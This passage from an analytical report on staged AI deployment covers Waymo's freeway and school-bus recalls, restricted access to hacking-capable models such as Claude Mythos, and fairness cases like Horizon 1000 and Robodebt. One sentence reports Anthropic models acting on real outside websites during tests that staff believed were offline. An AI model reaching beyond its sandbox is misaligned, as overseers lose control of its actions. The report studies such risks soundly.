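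California, which grants driverless permits in stages, then changed Waymo's permit to bar it from freeways starting November 11. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV cited three Waymos entering a closure on Highway 101 and another incident involving highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. A driver had filmed a Waymo trying to pass officers who were slowing traffic. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo left freeways everywhere, although the order applied only in California.

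Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall. The other concerns people directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the cars for that recall on November 6. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*).

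The easy start did not prepare the cars for this because driving on a freeway is a different task, even in the same city. As Voyage's chief executive had pointed out, a car on a freeway can't always stop in its lane. The software has to weigh a closed lane against the danger of braking or swerving in fast traffic, and years of driving on surface streets in Phoenix or San Francisco give little practice at doing that at 65 mph. In the June recall notice, Waymo said that its cars had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

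The incident in May was also a common failure, since seven copies of the same software made the same mistake in one day.

These incidents don't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers on freeways. People also drive into closed lanes, and without Waymo's freeway mileage or a count of human mistakes, nobody can compare the rates. But crash figures could not have revealed the danger to road workers, because none of the closed-lane incidents behind the November recall led to a crash.

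### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. On August 20, 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had earlier designed the cars to avoid getting in the way of buses, and the new software sometimes treated a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking it. The car then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

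By then Waymo's fleet had driven more than 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week, according to NHTSA's notice opening an investigation in October 2025. The older miles gave almost no evidence about this fault, because it appeared only with the new release. The fleet drove roughly 18 million miles between mid-September, when Waymo rolled out the release widely, and November 17, when it finished installing the fix. Police issued 12 citations, and there were no collisions.

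Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December, but the violations continued. In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a case in Austin on January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The software had stopped the car correctly before a person gave it the wrong answer, so updating the driving software alone might not prevent the next case.

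Five human drivers passed the same bus, so Waymo might break this law less often than people do. But that is little comfort to a child crossing the road, who gains nothing from the taxi.

In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had worked, because most known violations happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six. NHTSA is also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

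Austin's record is partly due to cameras on its school buses. Those on the bus in the January case film any vehicle that passes while the stop arm is out. A city without such cameras could have the same problem but report far fewer violations, which would make it look like a safer place to deploy.

### How to set the difficulty

A developer can measure how its software copes with harder streets before it removes the safety driver. Suppose safety drivers have to prevent a crash once every 50,000 miles in the suburbs and once every 5,000 in the city centre. The system's rate is then ten times higher in the centre, while human drivers, by Waymo's figures, have about 3.4 times as many injury crashes in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Because the system worsens more than human drivers do on harder streets, the developer should begin driverless service in the suburbs and keep a safety driver in the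 centre. If the two rates rose by about the same factor, the harder city would offer the larger gain.

Harder cities also give an answer sooner. If a fleet has no injury crashes at all, the number of miles it needs to show with 95% confidence that it beats human drivers is about

$$\text{miles needed} = \frac{3}{\text{human crashes per mile}}$$

By Waymo's benchmarks, the required distance is about 1.5 million miles in Phoenix and 450,000 in San Francisco. For crashes that cause serious injury or death, it is about 30 million miles in Phoenix and 7.7 million in San Francisco. A fleet no better than human drivers would have about three such crashes over the required distance in either city, so testing in San Francisco gives a faster answer but doesn't reduce the expected harm. Cruise's one reported injury in its first million miles looked good by this measure, but an early average cannot show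 how a company will handle its first severe crash.

The developer should also list what the first city lacks. Waymo says none of the cities in its crash figures has much snow, so those figures can't predict how its cars will drive in a northern winter. Heavy rain may be another gap. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo disclosed that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane. Cars in a dry city rarely encounter floods, although the recall report doesn't establish that this caused the problem.

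Each missing condition needs its own test, and most of these tests should count encounters with the condition rather than miles. For example, 300 encounters with a stopped school bus without a violation would show with 95% confidence that a taxi fails less than 1% of the time. If a taxi meets a stopped school bus once every 2,000 miles, the fleet would have to drive 600,000 miles to get that many encounters. A team that staged 30 a day with a hired bus on a closed track could finish in ten working days, and could repeat a shorter version before each new software release. A staged test with pre-planned signals won't reproduce everything that happens on a street. It should also include the remote assistant, since the car in Austin stopped correctly until a remote assistant told it to go.

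## Choose first users when the main danger is misuse

A developer can limit who its driverless taxis might hurt by choosing the city where they operate. Location doesn't provide the same protection with an AI that can find software flaws and write programs to exploit them. Someone in Phoenix can use it to break into a Boston hospital's computers as easily as those of a hospital nearby, as long as both are online. The risk depends instead on who can use the model and what they are allowed to do with it, so choosing the first setting essentially means choosing the first users.

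The number of people that misuse could reach (*R* in the harm formula) is very large wherever the model runs, because millions of machines share the same software. The developer can still lower the chance of harm (*p*) by keeping out people who would use the model to attack others, and reduce how long the harm lasts (*T*) by monitoring users and cutting off anyone who misuses the model.

Staged release goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI published its text generator GPT-2 in four steps over nine months, starting with the smallest version. OpenAI staged the release because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text.

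### Differential access

Differential access means giving defenders a capability before likely attackers get it, or giving defenders more of it. Ee and Kraprayoon, who coined the term in a 2025 report, write in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) that the aim is to make the gap between defenders and attackers as large as possible. That requires giving defenders access as well as keeping attackers out, because a developer that refuses everyone leaves defenders unprepared when an attacker gets a similar capability elsewhere.

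The strategy has three forms, depending on how dangerous the capability is.

| Approach | Suitable for | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Low risk, or a capability already freely available | Anyone, with extra help for important defenders | Attackers can use it too |
| Manage access | Medium risk | Users who pass checks, with different permissions for different tiers | Checks cost money and slow down honest users |
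| Deny by default | The highest risk, such as a model that gives a small gang the hacking skills of a state | A few closely supervised defenders | Most defenders go without |

To choose the users, a developer can work through four steps.

1. **Measure what the model can do.** Its strongest skill should set the restrictions. A model that is mediocre at monitoring networks but can break into them like a state agency counts as state-level.
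2. **Set a specific goal.** "Make software safer" leaves thousands of candidates, while "find the flaws in the operating systems that hospitals use" leaves a handful.
3. **Rate each candidate.** Criticality is how much other people depend on the organisation. Maturity is how well it can secure the model and put it to use.
4. **Choose the approach and the controls.** The controls include identity checks, limits on what each user can ask for, and logs that somebody reads.

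A maker of operating systems scores high on both ratings and should usually be among the first users. A water utility is just as critical but may have only one overworked IT manager, so it needs staff and training along with access. An independent security researcher is less critical but can find flaws in software that millions of people use. A small business that scores low on both ratings can wait, and will benefit mostly from fixes that others produce.

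### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered too good at hacking to release publicly. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. An attacker could use the flaw to crash any machine running OpenBSD simply by connecting to it.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to its model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for defensive work. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Open-source software is code that anyone can read and reuse, and volunteers maintain much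 of it.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It said then that nobody had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. Later in the year it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public with safeguards, and kept the Mythos models for vetted users. In October it moved Glasswing's members into a programme with three tiers, in which security professionals apply for the level of access their work needs and meet fewer automatic blocks. Over about six months, Glasswing moved from close to "deny by default" towards "manage access".

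### What the partners found and fixed

The best evidence on the partners' own software comes from public records of disclosed flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models. Before the launch, a Glasswing firm disclosed an average of 29 flaws a month. After it, that average rose by about 36 relative to the Chinese firms, and the rise was largest for flaws that could do the most damage.

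The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Disclosures rose by only about 40% relative to those of 26 large firms outside China. Part of the difference arises because that comparison ends in May, before the steepest part of the rise. Outside researchers, who had no access to Mythos, also reported roughly three times as many flaws to the Glasswing firms as before, so other causes, such as better public AI tools, probably contributed. The clearest sign of Mythos's effect is the increase in flaws found by the firms' own staff, from about four a month per firm to 32.

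Finding more flaws didn't noticeably slow fixes for the ones that firms disclosed. But a flaw usually stays secret until there is a fix, so the records omit most of the flaws still waiting for one. Anthropic said in a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about the first month. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month for the 13 firms. The two figures cover different groups, but at that pace 10,000 flaws would take 21 months to disclose.

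Mosk found no evidence that attackers used the additional flaws, but attacks didn't fall either. Each month, both before and after the launch, attackers exploited about 6.5 of the Glasswing firms' flaws within three months of disclosure. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell, but mainly because the number disclosed rose. Any fall in attacks may take longer to appear, because after the launch attackers were probably still using mostly exploits they had developed before it.

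### The queue in open-source software

Anthropic has also used its models to find flaws in open-source projects, where fixes have come much more slowly. By May, Anthropic (2026) had reported 1,596 flaws to the projects' maintainers and knew of 97 fixes. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 fixes. The share fixed doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unfixed flaws tripled from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Maintainers fixed about 23 a week over that period, and at that rate fixing the rest would take nearly four years.

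Some of those reports don't need a fix. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes 34 reports about curl, a tool for transferring data. Curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, judged that 19 of them were not vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. Both figures can be right, because Anthropic sent most of its reports without outside review, and the 94% includes real bugs that a maintainer may see no reason to fix. Maintainers have to check the unreviewed reports themselves, and by May some had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

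The number of fixes is disputed. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a security company that sells vulnerability data, counts the 217 entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed. Anthropic's total of 629 also includes fixes that maintainers released without telling Anthropic. By either count, most of the reported flaws are still open.

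The security expert Bruce Schneier objects that outsiders have to take much of this on trust (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic can't publish an unfixed flaw without helping attackers, so it publishes a hash of each finding, a string of characters computed from the details. When Anthropic later reveals the details, anyone can check them against the hash to confirm that they haven't changed. Until then, outsiders can't tell from the hash whether the flaw is real or serious.

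### OpenAI's broader list

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, admits far more people. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) reports that it has grown to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams responsible for critical software. Individuals verify their identity before doing potentially high-risk work, companies join through a separate route, and researchers who need the fewest restrictions join by invitation. OpenAI also made GPT-5.4-Cyber for them, a version of its model that permits more security work.

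A longer list of first users reaches defenders a company might never think to invite, such as the sole maintainer of an obscure but widely used library. It is also harder to police. An identity check confirms who someone is, which may deter them from misusing the model, but it reveals little about what they intend.

The two companies' choices were more consistent than they look, because Mythos Preview was the more dangerous model and a weaker model justifies a longer list of first users. In a US government test of writing working exploits, Mythos Preview achieved 57% of the attack goals, while OpenAI's later GPT-5.5 achieved 41%. Anthropic moved to tiers in October, which brought its approach closer to OpenAI's.

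### Is the head start long enough?

Defenders need a head start because AI speeds up attack more than defence. Suppose an attacker takes 30 days to find a software flaw and 30 to write code that exploits it. If AI cuts each step to three days, the attack takes six days instead of 60. A defender also takes 30 days to find the flaw, then 60 to write a fix, test it and get users to install it. If AI cuts only the search to three days, the defence takes 63 days instead of 90.

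*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) analyzes a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker, in which fixing a vulnerability takes more steps than attacking it. Releasing the model to the defender first was the developer's best choice in 80% to 95% of simulated cases. The inputs were estimates from language models, so the percentages deserve little weight, but the reasoning holds wherever this difference exists.

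How much the head start achieves depends mostly on the speed of fixing:

$$\text{flaws closed in time} = \min\big(F,\; r\,(L-d)\big)$$

*F* is the number of flaws found, *r* is the number fixed per month, *L* is the lead over attackers in months, and *d* is the number of months users take to install a fix. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Suppose a company finds 1,000 flaws and fixes 50 a month, and its customers take three months to install each fix. With a six-month lead, it closes 150 flaws before attackers catch up, and with a 12-month lead it closes 450. Finding 2,000 flaws instead of 1,000 wouldn't change either number, but fixing 100 a month would double both.

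The lead may already be running out. Mosk cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that leading Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, usually lag by about eight months. If those lags applied to Mythos Preview, its equivalents would appear between August and December 2026. They could take longer, because Mythos was an unusually large step. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, achieved only 21% of the goals in the exploit test.

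Anthropic can renew the lead over attackers by giving each new model to vetted defenders first, as it did again with Mythos 5.2 in November. This helps only if defenders fix the flaws already found before the next model arrives, because each new model adds more for the same people to fix.

Restricting a model delays some attackers more than others. A state agency with its own AI programme might lose a few weeks, while a small gang that depends on public models could lose a year. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) proposes estimating the delay for each kind of attacker before a release decision, so people can later compare the estimate with what happened.

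### When the list leaks

A restricted list of users protects the public only if people outside it can't get access. A handful of users in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). One member's job at an outside contractor helped the group get in, Fortune (2026) reported. The group had the model before CISA, the US agency responsible for cyber defence, did (Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026)).

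Bloomberg's source said the group hadn't used the model for hacking. But two weeks passed between the first access and the news report, and Anthropic was still investigating the day after the report (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model*, 2026). A criminal group could have found and exploited many flaws in those two weeks.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of organisations that have access. Suppose each organisation gives 50 people access, and each person has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of leaking it. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 22%. With 200, roughly the size of Glasswing after June, it is 63%. A developer can offset this by giving new members fewer permissions and by monitoring for unusual account activity, such as a sudden search for flaws in software unrelated to the account owner's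 work.

### Who gets left out

Under Glasswing, a private company, Anthropic, decided whose software would become safer first. All the launch partners have their headquarters in the United States, and Anthropic didn't name the organisations it added later. Anthropic itself has suggested that an independent body might eventually be better placed to do the work. In July, the US government took on part of it by announcing a clearinghouse that will check flaws found with AI and pass them to the defenders who need to know.

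The main argument for Anthropic's choice is that fixes spread. When Microsoft repairs Windows, a school in Peru gets the repair too. Mosk also found that outside researchers who had specialised in the Glasswing firms' code began reporting about two and a half times as many flaws in software from other companies outside China. They probably found it harder to compete with Mythos and moved to less protected code. The evidence is tentative because some of the shift may have begun before the launch.

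Fixes to shared software don't protect programs that only one country uses, such as its tax system. Most governments had to wait for access to AI that could search those programs for flaws. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence and that a supplier can withdraw it. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. Anthropic has since released newer Mythos models, but a country whose hospitals relied on the suspended ones would have needed an alternative.

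Excluding China and Russia also has a drawback, because Chinese firms make many home routers and cameras. Mosk notes that criminals assemble infected ones into large networks. The owner of an insecure router and the victims of an attack launched through it may all live in the United States. Still, Anthropic has an obvious reason not to give a hacking tool to companies that a rival government could compel to share it. A vetted defender elsewhere could partly remedy this by searching these products for flaws and reporting them to the manufacturer.

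Access is of little help to small defenders without the staff to use it. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that hospitals, utilities and ports often run old systems and can't compete with banks for security staff. They recommend working through companies that already protect many customers, sending engineers to work inside the organisations that most need help, and paying for tools designed for the equipment these organisations use. One US programme is spending over $40 million on automated tools to find and fix security flaws in hospital systems.

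Most of Anthropic's support has been in credits, including a further $35 million announced in August (ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026)). Credits pay for using the model but not for a person to check its work. The $4 million in donations, divided equally among the 680 open-source projects that have received reports, would be about $5,900 each, or perhaps two weeks of a good programmer's time. If fixing is the bottleneck, money for maintainers would probably get more flaws fixed than the same amount in credits.

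### The developer's own staff

A developer's own employees are usually the first to use a model, because they start working with it as soon as it is useful. Anthropic's staff began searching open-source software with an early version of Mythos Preview in February 2026, and the launch partners started using the model in about March.

Internal use is in some ways a good first setting. The users are few and expert, the company can record everything they do, and an engineer who sees something odd can talk to the people who trained the model. But an internal model may have access to the company's source code, its computers and the open internet. Anthropic's models have acted on real outside websites during internal use and in tests that staff wrongly believed were cut off from the internet. So people outside the company can be exposed to a model before they know it exists.

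Internal use also lacks the usual division of responsibility. The developer is its own host institution, and often no regulator has to approve the decision. Outsiders typically learn when internal use began and what went wrong only if the company tells them. A company has reason to keep some details of a model's design from competitors, but it could still give an independent evaluator the start date, the number of users, the model's permissions and a log of incidents.

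If rivals will catch up on a fixed date, each extra month of internal use shortens the partners' head start by a month. In the example above, a two-month delay would mean defenders close 100 fewer flaws in time. Skipping internal use would be worse, since the partners would then be the first to discover how the model behaves. A developer can shorten the delay by checking partners' security and signing contracts while its staff are still testing the model.

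## Decide who can fairly be asked to go first

In the eye-screening example, the rural clinics have the most to gain from the AI because their patients have so little care now. That also makes it less clear that a developer can fairly start with them. The first users put up with faults that later users never see, and people with little care usually also have little money and little access to lawyers.

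Some critics complain that starting among the poor makes them bear the errors of an immature system, and others that starting among the rich makes the people in greatest need wait, as most governments had to wait for Anthropic's models with strong hacking skills. Bill Gates, who chairs the Gates Foundation, which funds health care in poor countries, worries about the wait. In Rwanda in July 2026, he said that AI left to the market would benefit "a very narrow part of the world" and called this "a great injustice", according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026).

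Both complaints can be true of the same product. Suppose 1,000 people in a poor district develop tuberculosis each year, and staff find 300 of them. An AI that reads chest X-rays would find 800 in its first year and 900 in its second, after the developer fixes some faults.

| | Cases found in year 1 | Cases found in year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The district goes first and keeps the AI | 800 | 900 | 1,700 |
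| A rich city goes first and the district follows | 300 | 900 | 1,200 |
| The district goes first and then loses the AI | 800 | 300 | 1,100 |

If the district goes first, the AI misses 100 people in year 1 because of faults that the city's patients never encounter. Waiting would still be worse for the district, because staff would find 500 fewer cases that year. But if the developer leaves after the trial and sells the improved version to the city, the district bears the early errors, then loses access to the AI, and would have done better to wait its turn. The developer learns the same lessons whether it stays or leaves, so fairness here depends largely on what the developer owes the district afterwards.

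### Fair selection

Medical researchers have long faced this problem. In the 19th and early 20th centuries, they experimented mostly on poor patients in hospital wards, while the improved treatments went mainly to private patients. In the Tuskegee study, American researchers observed untreated syphilis in poor Black men and kept effective treatment from them long after it was widely available.

*The Belmont Report* (National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, 1979) responded with principles that still guide research in the United States. Its principle of justice concerns who receives the benefits of research and who bears the burdens. Researchers should choose people for reasons related to the problem under study, not because they are easily available, in a compromised position or easy to manipulate. Research should also not rely unduly on groups unlikely to benefit from the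 results.

A developer should be able to give a reason for deploying an AI in a particular place that relates to the AI's task. For example, a high rate of tuberculosis is a good reason to try an AI that detects tuberculosis in a district, while a regulator who asks few questions only makes the district convenient. Many districts have both, so it helps to ask whether the developer would still choose the district if its rules were as strict as those at home.

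Developers rarely describe a deployment as research, so an ethics committee may never see it. The commission's general rule was that an activity needs review if it includes any element of research. A pilot meant to find out whether an AI works would seem to need review, even if the staff think of it as ordinary care.

### Local needs and access afterwards

The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) last revised its *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* in 2016. The guideline on low-resource settings requires research to respond to the health needs or priorities of the community where it takes place. Sponsors must consult the community while they plan the research, and make every effort to provide any product that proves effective. *Revised CIOMS International Ethical Guidelines* (2016) points out that low-resource settings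 also exist within rich countries, so a clinic on the edge of a wealthy city can claim the same protection.

Access after the trial is harder to promise for software than for a vaccine. A vaccinated child stays protected after the researchers leave, but a clinic can keep using an AI only if it has electricity, an internet connection, updates and someone to pay for the model. The developer and the host have to agree before the trial on who will provide these, because the host has little bargaining power once the developer has the trial data.

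### Experiments on society

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he proposes 16 conditions for running such an experiment responsibly. Several concern safety and learning. For example, there should be no other reasonable way to get the knowledge, and those in charge should contain the risks, scale up gradually and avoid locking society into the technology.

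Other conditions concern the people exposed. They should know about the experiment and be able to influence it and withdraw from it. A body with democratic legitimacy should approve it. Those who run it should distribute the hazards and benefits fairly, and reverse any harm or compensate for it. Vulnerable people should be excluded, get extra protection or benefit particularly from the technology. This last condition allows deployment in a high-need niche, but only if the people there benefit, so the ethical case depends partly on the estimate of benefits.

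### When bystanders can't be asked

Unlike a patient, who can refuse to let an AI read an X-ray, a pedestrian can't refuse to share the road with a driverless car. The detectives in Philadelphia also had no say in whether an AI sent them a tip about a murder.

Under the CIOMS guidelines, an ethics committee may waive individual consent if the study would be impracticable without the waiver, has important social value and poses no more than minimal risk. A study in which an AI scores old hospital records without affecting anyone's care could meet all three conditions. It is harder to tell whether a trial of a driverless car poses only minimal risk. The car lowers a pedestrian's risk if it crashes less than human drivers do, but nobody can be sure of that on the first day.

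Van de Poel thinks individual consent is unworkable for many social experiments, because one objector could stop a whole city's trial. His conditions instead require collective approval and a continuing say for the people affected. For a driverless taxi, this could mean a city council vote, signs on the streets, a phone number for complaints and insurance that pays injured bystanders.

Collective approval works only if the people who approve the trial answer to the people exposed to it. Japan at least involves someone local by requiring the authorities to consult the mayor about a driverless service. But refugees can't vote in the country that hosts their camp, and a national majority can approve a trial in a region that opposes it. In such cases, fairness depends more on limiting exposure and guaranteeing compensation.

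### Horizon 1000

In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced a plan that raises most of these issues. According to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026), they are committing $50 million in funding, technology and technical support to bring AI to 1,000 African primary care clinics and their communities by 2028, starting in Rwanda. Africanews' *Rwanda to test AI powered technology in clinics* (2026) reports that the first stage covers more than 50 clinics and the money covers two years. This averages $25,000 per clinic per year, some of it provided as technology.

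One good reason to choose Rwanda is that it has about one health worker per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization recommends four. But *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* (Adegoke, 2026) gives another reason, the government's keenness on technology. The government has already bought blood deliveries by drone from Zipline. Its keenness could mean that it knows what its clinics need, or that it gives approval quickly.

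In Cullinan (2026), *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions to African Healthcare*, Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, says the country wants AI to support its more than 60,000 community health workers, for whom malaria makes up about 70% of cases. If the clinics get such a tool, the plan will respond to a local priority. The tool also has to work in the local language. Audace Niyonkuru, who runs the Rwandan company Digital Umuganda, told the Associated Press that AI without Kinyarwanda would be a serious barrier to effective care.

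It is less clear how much say patients had. Zawya's *Gates, OpenAI to drive AI adoption by health clinics* reports that OpenAI provides the technology and that the foundation and African governments oversee the work. OpenAI wrote of supporting African leaders and medical experts, but described no role for patients in choosing the tools. At least OpenAI also offers Americans the kind of product that Rwandans are trying out. Verified medical professionals in the United States can use a version of ChatGPT for clinicians for free, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026).

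OpenAI promised to learn openly and to judge success by what improves care, but it did not name an evaluator in its announcement. A separate scheme, Evidence for AI in Health, might provide that evaluation. Wellcome, a British health charity, is spending $60 million on the scheme with the Gates Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation to evaluate health AI in poorer countries. It started in February 2026 and will run for three years, according to Citizen Digital's *APHRC joins Ksh.7.7B global initiative to strengthen AI in health across Africa*.

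J-PAL's *Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH) initiative* says the first grants are for locally led studies of tools that help frontline workers with triage, diagnosis or referral. Horizon 1000 closely fits that description, although J-PAL, a research network that helps run EVAH, doesn't mention it. If EVAH funded a study of Horizon 1000, the Gates Foundation would be paying for both the deployment and the evaluation. That conflict of interest is less serious if the researchers can publish bad results without the foundation's permission.

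The evaluation is important because the Penda trial in Nairobi found no clear effect on patients' health. Okumu (2026), a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital who works on health AI, warns against celebrating before the evidence is complete in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. In late July, allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) described the aims of Horizon 1000 but gave no results.

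### What remains if the funding ends

Adegoke notes that earlier technology projects in poor countries struggled once the initial money ran out. Model fees may be the smaller part of the problem. Penda paid about four US cents per patient, so a clinic as busy as one of Penda's, with 25,000 visits a year, would pay about $1,000 a year. The clinic would also need computers, repairs, training and a reliable connection. Cullinan reports that Peter Sands, who heads the Global Fund, a large funder of treatment for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, told the World Economic Forum that many African clinics lack internet access and some lack power.

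*Without an Exit Plan, AI Partnerships Risk Becoming the New Tied Aid* (George, 2026) is more concerned with dependence. Rich countries used to require poor ones to spend aid on the donor's own goods, which could raise project costs by 15% to 30%. Free credits for one company's model come with no such requirement, but the clinic's records, training and routines gradually come to fit that model. By the time the credits run out, switching may cost more than paying whatever the company charges. George examined Anthropic's three-year agreement with Rwanda's government and found that the public announcement didn't cover what Rwanda would pay after the credits ran out or whether it had the right to leave.

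Supporters can answer some of these concerns. Gates called the $50 million "just the beginning", and in September his foundation pledged at least $1 billion for AI over two years, about 40% of it for health care, according to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026). A foundation director also said that governments' fear of lock-in led the foundation to fund public goods, such as open datasets in African languages. But more money only postpones the end of the funding, and a clinic with access to open datasets still doesn't know who will pay its bills in 2029.

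Some of the caution comes from inside the Gates Foundation. Its Africa director, Paulin Basinga, said in November that Africa should put basic services first and that AI is not always necessary, according to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Africa Chief Dr. Basinga Urges Africa to Prioritise Practical Ai* (2026).

Horizon 1000 does well on responding to local needs and reasonably well on selection. It is weakest on access afterwards, which the partners could fix by publishing the terms for each country.

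### Robodebt

Starting with people who have little power can go very badly. It did with two government systems that predated the current wave of AI and used simple rules rather than machine learning.

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits by comparing the income recipients had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits. Robodebt spread the A$26,000 in their tax records evenly over 26 fortnights, so they appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The welfare agency then demanded repayment unless the person could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

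Staff had previously made about 20,000 checks a year, and the automated system could start that many in a week. According to the Federal Court's 2021 class action judgment, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

The scheme's error rate depends on what counts as an error. If that includes any debt without a legal basis, every debt based only on averaged income was an error. Early government figures suggested that about one in five people who got a letter were found to owe nothing after they explained their income. That figure leaves out people who owed nothing but couldn't find their payslips or were too frightened to reply.

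Appeals helped individuals but didn't stop the scheme. Members of a tribunal ruled against income averaging as early as 2017, but the government neither appealed nor changed its method, and the tribunal didn't publish such decisions. Other recipients therefore had no way to learn that people in their position were winning. The government abandoned the method only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court.

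It later agreed to refund the money and pay A$112 million in compensation, about A$260 per person. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. These payments could not undo all of the harm. A royal commission, which called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023, heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

### Michigan's fraud system

In October 2013 Michigan began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment claims. When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant an online questionnaire. Many of these went to accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud without anyone reviewing the case. The state then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, plus interest, and could take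 the money from wages and tax refunds.

The state later reviewed 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong. In all, the state falsely accused about 40,000 people. It refunded about $21 million and in 2022 agreed to a $20 million settlement, seven years after it had stopped the automated findings. By then, some people had gone bankrupt or lost their homes.

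These agencies had to start with people on benefits, since they have no other clients, but they could have started with only some of them and with human checks. If staff in Michigan had investigated ten random cases before sending any demands, they would probably have found about nine errors. The people who received the demands had little chance of forcing such a check, because each of them saw only one case.

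### Need and the power to refuse

Horizon 1000 and Robodebt both started with poor people. Horizon 1000's clinic patients need medical care, but Robodebt sent people on benefits debt notices that the government wanted and they didn't need. Deciding whether people can fairly be asked to go first therefore means considering both how much they need what the system provides and what happens to them if they refuse it.

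| | Can refuse at little cost | Can't realistically refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Needs the service** | A clinic patient who can ask the nurse to decide without the AI | A refugee in a camp where only an AI can read X-rays |
| **Doesn't need the service** | A subscriber who tries a personal agent | A benefit recipient whom Robodebt selected |

Need is a reason to start with the people in the top row, but no one should be chosen to go first because they can't refuse. When people can't refuse, there is a stronger case for giving them notice, appeals and compensation. The refugee should perhaps get the AI, but with more protection than the subscriber.

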